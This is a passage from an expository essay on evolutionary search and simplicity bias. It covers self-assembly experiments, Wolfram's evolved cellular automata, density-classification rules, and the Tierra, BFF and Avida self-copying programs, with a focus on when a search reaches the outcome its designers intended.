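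Seventeen of these shapes have the two highest degrees of symmetry, and they made up about 30% of the outcomes. If all the shapes had been equally reachable, those 17 would have made up about one outcome in 770,000. By the odds formula, each of the 17 was on average about 330,000 times as reachable as each of the others. The assumption of equal reachability was therefore badly wrong for this search, although the shapes it favored were only simple and symmetric, and nobody had set out to find them.

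Johnston and colleagues looked for the same bias in nature and in a model of a living cell:

- **Proteins.** They analysed 34,287 protein complexes from a public database. Among complexes of six subunits, the most common arrangements were simple and highly symmetric.
- **RNA.** An RNA molecule folds into a structure that depends on its sequence. For molecules 30 letters long, about 3 million structures are possible, but only 17,603 appeared in a database of natural RNA. How often a structure appeared there had a correlation of 0.71 with how often random sequences folded into it.
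- **A gene network.** They randomly varied 156 parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle. The behaviour of normal yeast was the simplest they found, and also the most common.

This evidence is weaker than the tile experiment. Symmetric protein complexes might be common partly because they work better, and the database alone cannot rule that out. Johnston and colleagues think the bias is the main explanation because their tiles show a similar pattern even though symmetry gives them no advantage, but they concede that the close numerical match is probably partly luck. In the yeast model, many of the other behaviours might not have kept a cell alive, so the comparison is not limited to outcomes that would pass selection. Johnston and colleagues also expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes with small effects.

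Later work has extended the result. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) lists an exponential bias toward simple phenotypes among the recurring properties of genotype-phenotype maps. In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) replaced the square tiles with cubes and tried a billion random sets of assembly rules. Only 1.7% reliably produced a single finite shape. Among those, a shape's probability fell roughly exponentially with the information needed to specify its assembly.

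Symmetry was an imperfect guide to simplicity. A row of four cubes has the same symmetry as a square of four, but needs considerably more assembly information because it cannot reuse its parts as well. Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five kinds of cube, which ruled out some shapes. An L-shape of *n* cubes needs *n* − 1 kinds to assemble reliably, so no search in that system could have produced a reliable L-shape of more than six cubes, however highly the designers scored it.

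### When the commoner outcome beats the better one

The tile experiment compared outcomes with equal scores, but the bias can be strong enough to outweigh a higher score. Martin and colleagues tested this on biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Dawkins created for *The Blind Watchmaker*. Nine whole-number genes determine how each figure branches. Within the range they studied, 46 million genotypes produce about 10 million different figures. Some simple figures have around 100,000 genotypes each, while about 9 million figures have only two each.

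In one set of simulations, a population began with one figure and could evolve into either of two fitter ones. Mutations produced one of these about 50 times as often as the other, but the rarer one was fitter. No single mutation led from the more common figure to the rarer one. Across all the fitness values tested, the more common figure usually took over first, often before the rarer one had appeared even once and selection could favor it.

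In another simulation, all tree-like figures were equally fit and no others could survive, as if a designer had asked for a tree and would accept any kind. The figures that evolved still differed in frequency by several orders of magnitude, in line with the number of genotypes that produced each one.

But Martin and colleagues point out that most of the figures Dawkins chose to show in the book are complex, with very few genotypes each. If all the outcomes being compared are about equally rare, there is little bias between them, and the counting argument's assumption is roughly right. Each complex figure is unlikely, but there are so many of them that a random mutation may still produce a complex figure more often than a simple one. The bias therefore does not mean that a search will usually end with something simple.

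### When simplicity helps the designers

The bias helps only if the intended outcome is simpler than the unintended ones that pass the same tests. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* similarly argues that, under natural selection, a bias toward certain structures helps organisms adapt only if those structures are advantageous.

Suppose the designers want a program that adds two numbers, and suppose, as an idealisation, that each extra bit in a program's description halves its probability. An unwanted program might add correctly except on one of a million untested inputs, where it returns zero. Specifying that input takes about 20 bits, which alone makes the program about a million times less likely than the correct one. There are a million such programs, so if they needed no other extra code, together they would be about as likely as the correct program.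 But each also needs code for "except when the input is". If that takes another ten bits, all million together are about a thousand times less likely than the correct program. The number of unwanted programs hardly matters here, because the more there are, the more information it takes to specify any one of them.

For the robots, the bias probably works against the designers, because heading for the nearest red patch is presumably simpler than recognising a ball. If a controller that seeks red takes 20 fewer bits to describe than one that recognises balls, the same idealisation makes it about a million times more likely. Trials with balls of other colours would eliminate the red-seeking controller, but the bias would then favour the simplest controller that still passed, perhaps one that pushes any round object.

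The score can also favour simple outcomes. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that simple criteria tend to have simple best solutions, which would make symmetry common in nature even if variation were not biased towards it. Designers who write a short score for a complicated goal may therefore find that simple outcomes are favoured both because they arise more often and because they score best.

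However, selection does not always favour the simplest candidate. Rappeport and Nitzan simulated populations of mathematical functions that respond to changing signals from an environment. They measured a function's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters, and the environment's complexity by the number in the ideal response. Simple functions did best at first, but over time the winners usually had about as many parameters as the ideal response. More complex functions often had the top score in a single generation, but a different one won each time because they were fitting temporary noise.

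This suggests that a long search with varied tests can overcome an early advantage for solutions that are too simple, while a search that stops early may keep them. But the model has no mutation and starts with every type of function present, so it cannot show whether a search would find the right one. The varied signals also test the whole ideal response, and selection could not match any part they left untested.

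Designers may be able to make an intended outcome easier to reach by starting close to it. In a 2025 paper, Dingle and colleagues tested a second bound, on the probability that a mutation turns one phenotype into another. This bound depends on how much extra information is needed to describe the new phenotype once the old one is known, so a complex outcome can be a likely next step if it closely resembles what the population already has. The five models they used included models of seal teeth and daily biological rhythms. The bound was informative in most of the five, with a simplified model of protein folding as a possible exception, but it rarely met all three of their standards for prediction.

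## Experiments that evolve cellular automata

In a small family of cellular automata, researchers can run every rule to see which behaviors exist, then repeat an evolutionary search many times to measure which of those behaviors it reaches.

### Evolving long but finite lives

Stephen Wolfram set up a very simple search of this kind in 2024. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* gives the full account, and Wolfram (2025) is the journal version, with the same title. The automaton is a single row of cells, each white, red or blue. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which gives 27 possible neighbourhoods. Three white cells must always produce white, which leaves 26 free entries and 3<sup>26</sup>, or about 2.5 trillion, possible rules.

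Every pattern starts from one red cell in a white row. A rule's score is its lifetime, the number of steps until the row is all white again. A rule whose pattern never dies scores zero. The search begins with the null rule, in which every entry is white. At each step it makes one of 52 changes at random (two other colours for each of 26 entries) and keeps the new rule if its lifetime is finite and no shorter than before.

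This was enough to produce intricate patterns that lived for 107, 162 and 723 steps. Wolfram also ran 100 random sequences of mutations. Lifetimes stayed level for long stretches and then jumped, often because of a single mutation, but the runs did not seem to get stuck permanently.

Much of the change during a plateau consists of neutral mutations, which leave the lifetime as it was. A small example shows why they matter. Suppose a rule has only one entry that is not white: a red cell between two white cells becomes blue. The starting cell turns blue and then dies, so the lifetime is two steps, and no single change can lengthen it without making the pattern live for ever. But two changes together can:

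1. A white cell with white on its left and red on its right now becomes blue. The pattern is two blue cells wide after the first step, but it still dies on the second.
2. A blue cell with white on its left and blue on its right now stays blue. The left-hand blue cell survives one step longer, and the lifetime is three.

Neither change alone would have lengthened the lifetime. When Wolfram accepted only mutations that increased the score, the three-colour search stopped after one improvement.

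Neutral mutations are common because a pattern may never use some of its rule's entries. The last rule in one of Wolfram's runs used only 18 of the 26 entries. Each of the other eight could take any of three values, so 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, rules produce the same pattern.

### What exists and what the search can reach

To compare the search with a complete list, Wolfram turned to a smaller family of two-colour rules. In these rules, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours on either side, and mirror-image neighbourhoods must give the same result. He ran all 524,288 rules in the family. Of these, 77,624 have finite lifetimes, but they produce only 77 different patterns, an average of about a thousand rules per pattern.

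The search can reach 75 of the 77 patterns from the null rule. It cannot reach the other two because every chain of single mutations leading to them passes through a rule the search would reject, because either its lifetime is shorter or its pattern never dies.

Without the mirror-image condition there are about two billion rules, and the longest finite lifetime is 308 steps. In a sequel, the Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, Wolfram mapped every upward route through this family. He had to start from a rule with two entries already filled in, because no acceptable single mutation lengthens the null rule's lifetime. Of the 606,081 routes, 1,260 (about 0.2%) lead to a pattern that lives 308 steps. This count merges rules that have the same lifetime and can mutate into each other. Without merging, the share falls to about 0.007%.

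The highest-scoring pattern in this family, the 308-step one, is among the hardest to reach. Of the 2,407 patterns on the map, 984 are dead ends that can't be improved further, and some die very early. Only about 3% of the patterns lie on a route to the 308-step pattern, and Wolfram notes that anyone guiding evolution towards it would have to block many "exit ramps".

A larger family of rules can make a target easier to reach. When Wolfram searched for rules whose patterns last exactly 50 steps, most three-colour runs got stuck close to 50, although the family contains many rules that meet the target. With four colours there are about 10<sup>38</sup> rules, and most runs reached exactly 50. A four-colour rule has 189 possible single mutations instead of 52, so the search has more ways forward from each rule.

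The choice of automaton also matters when the rule stays fixed and the search varies the starting pattern. *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata* (2025) describes searches for starting patterns that grow into a target picture. Each run used a population of 1,000 and a million births. Matching the picture was difficult under the rules of the Game of Life, but the search found a reasonable approximation under a related rule called Coral.

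### Whether long life requires a complicated pattern

When Wolfram selected automata for long lifetimes, different runs usually found different mechanisms, which supports the premise that many different systems score well. The premise failed when he selected for the greatest width relative to height. Nearly every run then found the same mechanism, presumably because these automata have no other way to produce that shape.

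Wolfram also argues that long lifetimes require complicated patterns. He ran all two billion two-colour rules in the family, and the 100 patterns with the longest lifetimes are all ornate. Because the search was exhaustive, he could not have missed a simple pattern that lasts as long. An evolutionary search that reaches a lifetime of more than 100 steps must therefore produce an ornate pattern, regardless of chance events along the way. He calls this "computational necessity".

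The argument is hard to dispute within that family, except that "ornate" is a judgement by eye. It is less convincing as a general law. In the sequel, Wolfram evolved Turing machines to run as long as possible before halting, and the long-running ones tended to be more regular than the long-lived automata. The longest-running one he showed from the search worked in a systematic, mechanical way, so a long life can have a fairly simple cause in a different kind of system.

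Even in cellular automata, part of a pattern's long lifetime can be easy to explain. One evolved three-colour rule produces a blade-shaped region whose two edges move at constant speeds until they meet, so once the blade has formed, we can predict roughly when it will vanish. Wolfram found no explanation for why the blade forms from a single red cell, short of running the rule, as computational irreducibility would lead us to expect.

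### Protecting the weaker rules

In *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, Houghton (2025) used Wolfram's three-colour task to test whether the way a search treats its weaker candidates affects the scores it reaches. The population had 100 rules in 25 groups of four. In each generation, the program replaced the lowest-scoring group with offspring of the highest-scoring one. An offspring took each entry at random from one of two parents and often received a mutation. A pattern still alive after 3,000 steps counted as living for ever.

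In one version, a group's score was the sum of its members' lifetimes. After 5,000 generations, the longest lifetime in the population had a median of 48.5 steps across 100 trials. In the other version, the group's score was the lifetime of its best member, and the median was 149, or 276.5 in 18 longer trials. A population with no groups or breeding reached only 40. The difference between 40 and 149 is larger than it may seem, because among ten million random rules, lifetimes above 149 were about 29 times rarer than lifetimes above 40.

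Houghton calls the second version, which counts only the best member of each group, cooperation because one long-lived rule protects the other three. The rules do not help each other in any other way, so the experiment in effect tests what happens when a search keeps weak candidates for longer. Keeping them preserved variety. In a typical trial of this version, 29 of the 100 rules shared the final lifetime of 167 steps, compared with 97 that shared a lifetime of 52 steps in a typical trial that summed the lifetimes.

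Houghton did not carefully tune either version's settings, so a different mutation rate might narrow the gap. Still, the two versions produced very different results even though they used the same family of rules and measured each rule in the same way.

### Hitting a target by coincidence

In November 2025 Wolfram published experiments with more specific goals, in the Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?*. The experiments used four colours and ran each rule for 50 steps from a single cell. One goal was a final row of three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow. The search counted the cells with the wrong colour and kept any mutation that did not increase the count.

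One run produced the three blocks perfectly after about 4,000 mutations, but most still had errors after 10,000. The patterns typically became irregular, then more orderly as the errors disappeared. Simple rows took fewer mutations to reach than complicated ones. There are 4<sup>101</sup> ways to colour the final 101 cells but only 4<sup>63</sup> rules, so the rules can produce at most about one row in 10<sup>22</sup>.

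Another goal was for all four colours to be equally common in the final row, in any arrangement. Since 101 cells cannot be divided equally among four colours, the best possible result is one cell away from equality, and the search found many rules that achieved it. Wolfram then counted the colours at other steps for three of these rules. One rule made a simple pattern and kept the colours balanced throughout. The other two were balanced at step 50 but not at the steps on either side of it.

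All three rules match the intention if the designers only care about step 50, but two of them don't if the designers wanted a rule that keeps colours in balance. The score doesn't show this mismatch, which appears at step 51. The robot that fetches anything red has the same problem.

Other goals had similar results. When Wolfram evolved rules to make triangles that widen at a given slow rate, many soon departed from that rate if he ran them for longer. For rates above about 0.741 cells per step, the search tended to "cheat", in his word, by putting a wide "hat" on top of the pattern instead of producing sides with a steady slope. Rules evolved to make diamonds did not continue to make them.

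### Selecting under perturbation

The colour-balancing rules were also fragile. Changing a single cell typically set off a growing region of changes that left the colours far from balanced. Wolfram therefore changed the selection step so that the program ran each mutated rule both normally and with a few perturbations. It kept the mutation only if none of these runs scored worse than before.

The rules that evolved in this way hardly changed when Wolfram perturbed them again, and their patterns were usually simple, perhaps because damage is more likely to stay small in a simple repeating pattern. In an irregular pattern, one altered cell tends to affect more and more of its surroundings, so a rule that balances the colours by coincidence will usually fail a perturbed run. This may be why the earlier rules were fragile. When Wolfram accepted even slightly inexact solutions, the complicated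 patterns began to return.

This is direct evidence that varied tests can change which high-scoring rules survive, but Wolfram shows only a few examples and does not report how often the method works. Selection under perturbation also protects only against disturbances like those tested. A rule can withstand a changed cell and still not keep its colours balanced at every step, unless the score covers those steps too.

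### Deciding which symbol is in the majority

A much older set of experiments tested whether evolution could find a rule that coordinates distant cells. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, worked with a ring of 149 cells, each 0 or 1. Every cell should end as 1 if the ring starts with more 1s than 0s, and as 0 otherwise. This is trivial for a computer with a counter but hard for a cellular automaton, because no cell has access to the whole ring.

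In these experiments, each cell's next state depended on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side. Seven cells have 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possible settings, so a rule is a string of 128 bits and there are 2<sup>128</sup> rules. The obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of the seven, scored zero on 10,000 random rings because patches of 1s and patches of 0s form quickly and then neither kind replaces the other.

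The search kept a population of 100 rules. In each generation it did the following:

1. It created 100 new starting rings, half with a majority of 1s and half with a majority of 0s. Their densities, meaning their shares of 1s, were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.
2. It ran every rule on every ring for up to about 300 steps. A rule's score was the fraction of rings on which it reached the correct final state, with no credit for coming close.
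3. It kept the 20 best rules unchanged.
4. It made 80 new rules by joining the first part of one surviving rule to the last part of another, then flipping two random bits.

A run lasted 100 generations, and the researchers did 300 runs. Mitchell and colleagues write that "several" of these produced a sophisticated rule. The exact count is in a later paper, where Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, sort the 300 runs by the method their best rules used:

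| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Nearly always give the same answer | 11 |
| Expand blocks of one symbol | 280 |
| Compare regions by means of moving boundaries | 9 |

### The common solution

A typical block-expanding rule turns the ring to all 0s unless the ring starts with a block of about seven or more adjacent 1s. If it does, the rule expands that block until it fills the ring. About half the runs produced rules of this kind, and most of the others produced the reverse, which expands blocks of 0s.

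Block length is a proxy for the majority, since long blocks of 1s are more likely when there are many 1s. Rules that relied on this proxy scored about 0.9 during selection. The researchers then gave one of these rules a harder test of 10,000 rings in which each cell was set by an independent coin toss. Most such rings have between 42% and 58% 1s, so the majority is narrow. The rule's score fell to 0.652 on rings of 149 cells, 0.515 on 599 cells and 0.503 on 999 cells, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

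Ring size matters so much because larger rings are more likely to contain a block of 1s long enough for the rule to expand. If each cell is set by a coin toss, a block of seven or more 1s begins at any given cell with a probability of 1/256. The chance of at least one such block is roughly 44% on a ring of 149 cells, 90% on 599 and 98% on 999. On the largest rings, the rule almost always expands a block and classifies the ring as having more 1s, which is right about half the time.

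### The rare solution

Nine runs, or 3%, produced rules that compare whole regions. The performance of one of these rules depends much less on the size of the ring. In the same harder test, it scored 0.769 on 149 cells, 0.725 on 599 and 0.714 on 999.

The rule first turns neighbourhoods that are mostly 1s into solid regions of 1s, and does the same for 0s. Where a region of 1s is to the left of a region of 0s, the boundary between them stays still. Where the order is reversed, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s grows between them, spreading one cell per step in both directions.

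Suppose the ring has settled into one region of 60 zeros and one of 89 ones:

1. The checkerboard starts where the 0s meet the 1s and eats into both regions at the same speed.
2. After 60 steps it has used up all the 0s. There are still 29 ones left, and the checkerboard is 120 cells wide.
3. The checkerboard's left edge has now reached the still boundary at the far end of the 0s. The collision produces a new boundary, with 1s behind it and the checkerboard ahead, that moves right at three cells per step.
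4. The checkerboard's right edge is still moving in the same direction at one cell per step. The new boundary gains two cells on it every step and catches it after another 60 steps. The two boundaries destroy each other, leaving the ring full of 1s.

With more regions, the same process decides between the smaller ones first and then the larger ones. The researchers call the boundaries particles because they carry information across the ring and perform the computation when they collide. No entry in the 128-bit table refers to a region or its size. In *The evolution of emergent computation*, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1995) therefore cite such rules as evidence that a simple evolutionary process can produce sophisticated methods of computing.

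In one successful run, the best rule in generation 0 turned every ring to 1s and scored 0.5. By generation 8, a rule that scored 0.61 produced the checkerboard, but the checkerboard did nothing useful yet. When the researchers changed the rule to remove it, the score stayed the same. Later mutations altered the speeds of the boundaries. In generation 16, the boundary between 1s and 0s still drifted by half a cell per step, so a region of 0s could be overrun by a smaller region of 1s. By generation 18, that boundary stood still, which made the comparison of their sizes fair. As in Wolfram's experiments, a change with no effect on the score later became part of a better solution.

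### Why most runs stopped too early

The easy rings were necessary to get the search started. When Mitchell and colleagues selected rules using rings whose cells were set by coin toss, the search very rarely found good rules, because nearly every ring had almost equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and early rules gained nothing from being slightly better. When densities were spread evenly, a crude rule could score some points on rings that were almost all 0s or almost all 1s.

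Later, the same rings became too easy. Only about one in six had between 42% and 58% 1s, the range where the block-expanding rules do badly. On 149-cell rings filled by coin toss, the particle rule scored about 12 percentage points higher than the block-expanding one. If that advantage were limited to the close cases, it would add only about two points to the score used in selection. The score of a rule that is right 90% of the time varies by about three points from one sample of 100 rings to the next, so selection would often fail to favor the better rule. Mitchell and colleagues were exploring a version in which the test cases evolve too.

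Another obstacle was that every ring used in selection had 149 cells, so rules that worked only at that size were not penalized. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber also found, in *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, that successful early rules treated 0s and 1s differently, although the two digits have equivalent roles in the task. Expanding blocks of 1s while ignoring blocks of 0s raised the score quickly but ultimately kept the search from finding the best methods.

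The researchers wanted coordination across the ring, and 9 of 300 runs produced it, so the true rate for this search is probably between 1% and 6%. This rate measures how often the search reaches coordination, but it does not show how many of the 2<sup>128</sup> rules use each method. Block-expanding rules may have evolved more often because there are more of them, because they are easier to reach from a random start, or both. The counting argument relies on the first explanation, and the history of the runs gives clear evidence for the second.

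The unwanted rules also performed worse than the wanted ones, even on the task the designers had scored. These runs failed because the search ended on a worse solution, not because two equally good solutions earned the same score. The designers could have noticed this by testing the winners on harder rings.

### A target that no rule can hit

Even the particle rule was wrong on about a quarter of the close cases. Fukś (1997), in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, credits Land and Belew with proving in 1995 that no single two-state rule can do the task perfectly on rings of every size.

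*Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* shows that a rule that classified every ring correctly would have to keep the density of 1s constant. Suppose one step of the rule lowers the number of 1s in some pattern. We can put many copies of that pattern on a large ring and add a long block of 0s or 1s to bring the total to just over half 1s. The rule must leave solid blocks alone, apart from a few cells at their ends, because all 0s and all 1s are its final answers. After one step, the ring has fewer than half 1s, so the correct answer has changed from all 1s to all 0s. But the ring ends in the same state whether we start from before or after that step, so the rule must misclassify one of the two starting points. The same argument works in reverse for a rule that raises the number of 1s.

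So a perfect rule could never change the density of 1s. But it would have to turn a ring with 51% 1s into one with 100%, which is a contradiction.

Small changes to the task make a perfect solution possible. Fukś runs two rules in succession. The first, Rule 184, moves each 1 to the cell on its right if that cell holds a 0, like cars in traffic. The number of 1s stays the same, but after about half as many steps as the ring has cells, no two copies of the minority symbol are adjacent. The second, Rule 232, gives each cell the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, which removes the isolated minority symbols. This always gives the right answer, but something outside the ring has to count the steps and switch the rules. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) notes that a single rule can perfectly solve a different global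 problem, determining whether the number of 1s is odd.

No rule in the search space can therefore perform the original task perfectly, and the most the designers could hope for was a rule that made fewer mistakes. The evolutionary search itself would not have shown them this, because the score stops rising both when a run has stalled and when it has reached the limit of what is possible.

### What small worlds can and cannot show

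These experiments allow exact claims. Wolfram knows that two of the 77 patterns are unreachable because he has the complete map, and Mitchell and colleagues established that the early checkerboard was useless by removing it. In a larger system, researchers can't tell from a failed search whether what they were looking for is absent, unreachable or just rare, and they can seldom isolate one part of an evolved mechanism so cleanly.

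The percentages do not carry over to larger systems. The share of runs that find a given solution depends on the family of rules, the kind of mutation and the length of the search, and Wolfram's four-colour runs show that a search that fails in one family can succeed in a larger one. He mapped families completely only up to about two billion rules, while the density experiments searched among 2<sup>128</sup>, far too many to check. Even a modestly larger family can contain rules with much longer lifetimes. The longest lifetime Wolfram found among the symmetric three-colour rules was 2,194 steps, but a sample from the full three-colour family included a rule that lasts 10,863 steps, alternating between repetitive and seemingly random behaviour with no visible sign that it will ever die.

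## Evolution in populations of self-copying programs

In the cellular automaton experiments, a separate program scored every rule and made the copies. Programs that copy themselves can evolve under implicit fitness alone, so researchers don't have to specify what the programs should become.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray wanted digital organisms to evolve structures that he had neither designed nor foreseen. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer with a memory, or "soup", of about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions, which found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same length and copied itself there. He had written this ancestor to debug the simulator, and it could only copy itself.

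The programs take turns on the processor. Once they fill 80% of the memory, Tierra deletes some, starting mostly with the oldest and those that cause errors. It also flips bits at random, both in memory and during copying.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. They depend on the way Tierran programs find their place in memory. A program marks important points in its code with short patterns made of two do-nothing instructions, 0 and 1. To jump somewhere, it searches for the nearest pattern that is the complement of a given one, with 0s and 1s exchanged. The ancestor marks its copying routine with 1100 and its end with 1110. One mutation is enough to produce a parasite:

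1. A bit flips in the marker of the copying routine, which changes from 1100 to 1110, the marker for the end.
2. The program now finds its "end" too early and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80.
3. It copies only those 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine.
4. When the offspring searches for the routine, it finds none in its own code, but the search continues for another few hundred instructions into neighbouring programs. If an ancestor is close enough, the offspring runs the ancestor's routine and uses it to copy itself.

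Parasites can use a host's copying routine because Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code, but not overwrite it. They harm hosts only by competing with them, since the parasites' shorter programs take less time to copy. If hosts become rare, most parasites are too far from a copying routine to use it, so they die out and the hosts recover.

Ray found that some 79-instruction hosts resisted the 45-instruction parasites, and that a 51-instruction parasite overcame this resistance. Programs he called hyper-parasites exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite, so the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. After hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves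 only next to similar neighbours. Cheats with 27 instructions then exploited these programs.

The parasites also kept the population varied. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths into one soup without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only eight lengths were left. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's own.

Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he had "no idea" Tierra would produce all these types. But they matched his intention, because he wanted something he had not foreseen. Almost any complicated surprise would have matched it, so Tierra is weak evidence on whether unintended outcomes outnumber intended ones.

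Tierra had no score, but Ray still influenced the outcome through how it divided processor time. When every program got the same amount per turn, short programs had an advantage. The shortest self-copier to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. When longer programs got more than a proportional share, program length usually increased to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000.

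### Self-copiers from random programs

Ray started with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random ones. Their main experiments use BFF, an extension of a tiny programming language. The soup contains 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and most of the others do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the simulation does the following:

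1. It pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string as one program, which can copy bytes from one place in the string to another and so overwrite itself.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

The simulation never adds, removes or scores programs. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copiers took over the population within 16,000 epochs. One self-copier was a loop that copied a byte, moved the reading and writing positions in opposite directions, and started again. This wrote the copy backwards, but the copy matched the original because the program was the same in both directions.

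Some soups might have contained a self-copier from the start, or a lucky mutation might have produced one. The researchers ran three controls to test these explanations:

- **No mutation.** Takeovers were about as common as before. When the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, about half the runs had one.
- **Short runs.** After only 128 epochs, self-copiers had taken over in 3 of 1,000 random soups.
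- **Seeded runs.** When the researchers added one hand-written self-copier at the start, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs.

If one self-copier takes over a soup 22% of the time, three takeovers in 1,000 short runs suggest that only about 14 of the soups contained one at or near the start. Self-copiers that appear by chance this early therefore cannot explain most of the takeovers in the long runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

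In July 2026, members of the same Google team revised this conclusion. The earlier experiments had detected self-copiers only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for individual programs, which runs each one next to random bytes for five rounds and checks how much of it is still there and has been passed on. They could then compare how many programs different methods go through before the first self-copier appears:

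| Source of the programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Bytes drawn at random from all 256 values | 29 million |
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Bytes drawn at the rates seen in soups shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Half the bytes instructions, on average | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long. A program whose read and write positions start 64 bytes apart copies each byte to the matching place in its neighbour.

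Interaction was therefore a better search method than blind sampling but worse than sampling from a well-chosen mixture of bytes. The mixture also mattered when the programs changed gradually. When each byte had a 1-in-200 chance of changing per round, the search took about 950 million programs if the new bytes were uniformly random and 1.9 million if they came from the best mixture. This 500-fold difference comes entirely from which variants the search tends to produce. However, the researchers had to choose the mixture, while the soup began with uniformly random bytes. Interaction is also necessary for a takeover, since a program that never meets another cannot spread.

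The programming language makes an even larger difference. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write takes 60 bytes. A variant of SUBLEQ allows one of 25 bytes. When the researchers put a self-copier into either kind of soup, it often took over, but none arose from random programs in billions of executions. SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, so this is a clear case of a search not finding something that exists in its search space.

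### Rewards for simpler functions in Avida

Avida is another system of self-copying programs, but its designers can reward particular behaviour with extra processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to test whether evolution could produce a complex function they had chosen in advance.

Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. In each program, 15 instructions copied the program and the other 35 were filler. Mutations could insert or delete an instruction, or replace one with any of 26 kinds. Each offspring replaced a neighbour or its parent, so the population stayed the same size.

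Programs could earn more processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on two strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), outputs a 1 wherever the two strings have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions does any logic. It is called *nand*, and it gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five uses of it:

1. *p* = nand(*a*, *b*)
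2. *q* = nand(*a*, *p*)
3. *r* = nand(*b*, *p*)
4. *s* = nand(*q*, *r*), which is 1 if *a* and *b* differ
5. nand(*s*, *s*), which reverses *s* and so is 1 if they are equal

A program also needs instructions to read the inputs, move intermediate results and output the answer at the right moment. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions and included no code for copying itself.

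The first time a program performed a function, its processing speed was multiplied by 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the smallest number of *nand* operations the function needs. The simplest functions doubled the speed and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
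| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The middle row covers all 36 environments that leave out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved in at least one population in every environment, so no particular simpler function was necessary. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance.

The result for EQU alone cannot plausibly be due to chance. Those populations even produced more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. Fifty failures suggest a success rate below about 7% under these conditions, though they do not prove that EQU can never evolve this way.

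Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the steps towards EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, because it explains complex features as modifications of simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer for biology, but the objection still matters to someone designing a search, who needs to know some simpler tasks that lead towards the one they want. This was easy with logic functions, and the 36 environments show that the list of simpler tasks didn't have to be complete.

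### Different routes to the same function

Lenski and colleagues saved the full ancestry of each population, so they could follow the origin of EQU one mutation at a time. They counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into a program that performs EQU, but the 23 lineages that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 steps.

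In the most closely studied population, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The mutation at step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest rewarded functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype, but the next mutation in one of them produced EQU.

The researchers tested whether the harmful mutation was necessary or just happened to come first by reversing it in the first program that performed EQU, and the program could no longer perform EQU. In five of the 23 lineages, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on it. A search like Wolfram's, which rejects any change that lowers the score, could not have reached EQU through these mutations. In Avida, a weakened program can survive for a while, occasionally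 long enough to gain the mutation that produces EQU.

The first EQU program in the closely studied population had 60 instructions. The researchers disabled them one at a time and found that 35 were essential for EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. The last mutation therefore completed a mechanism that had mostly evolved earlier through selection for other functions, even though removing any one of the 35 instructions from the finished program stops it from performing EQU.

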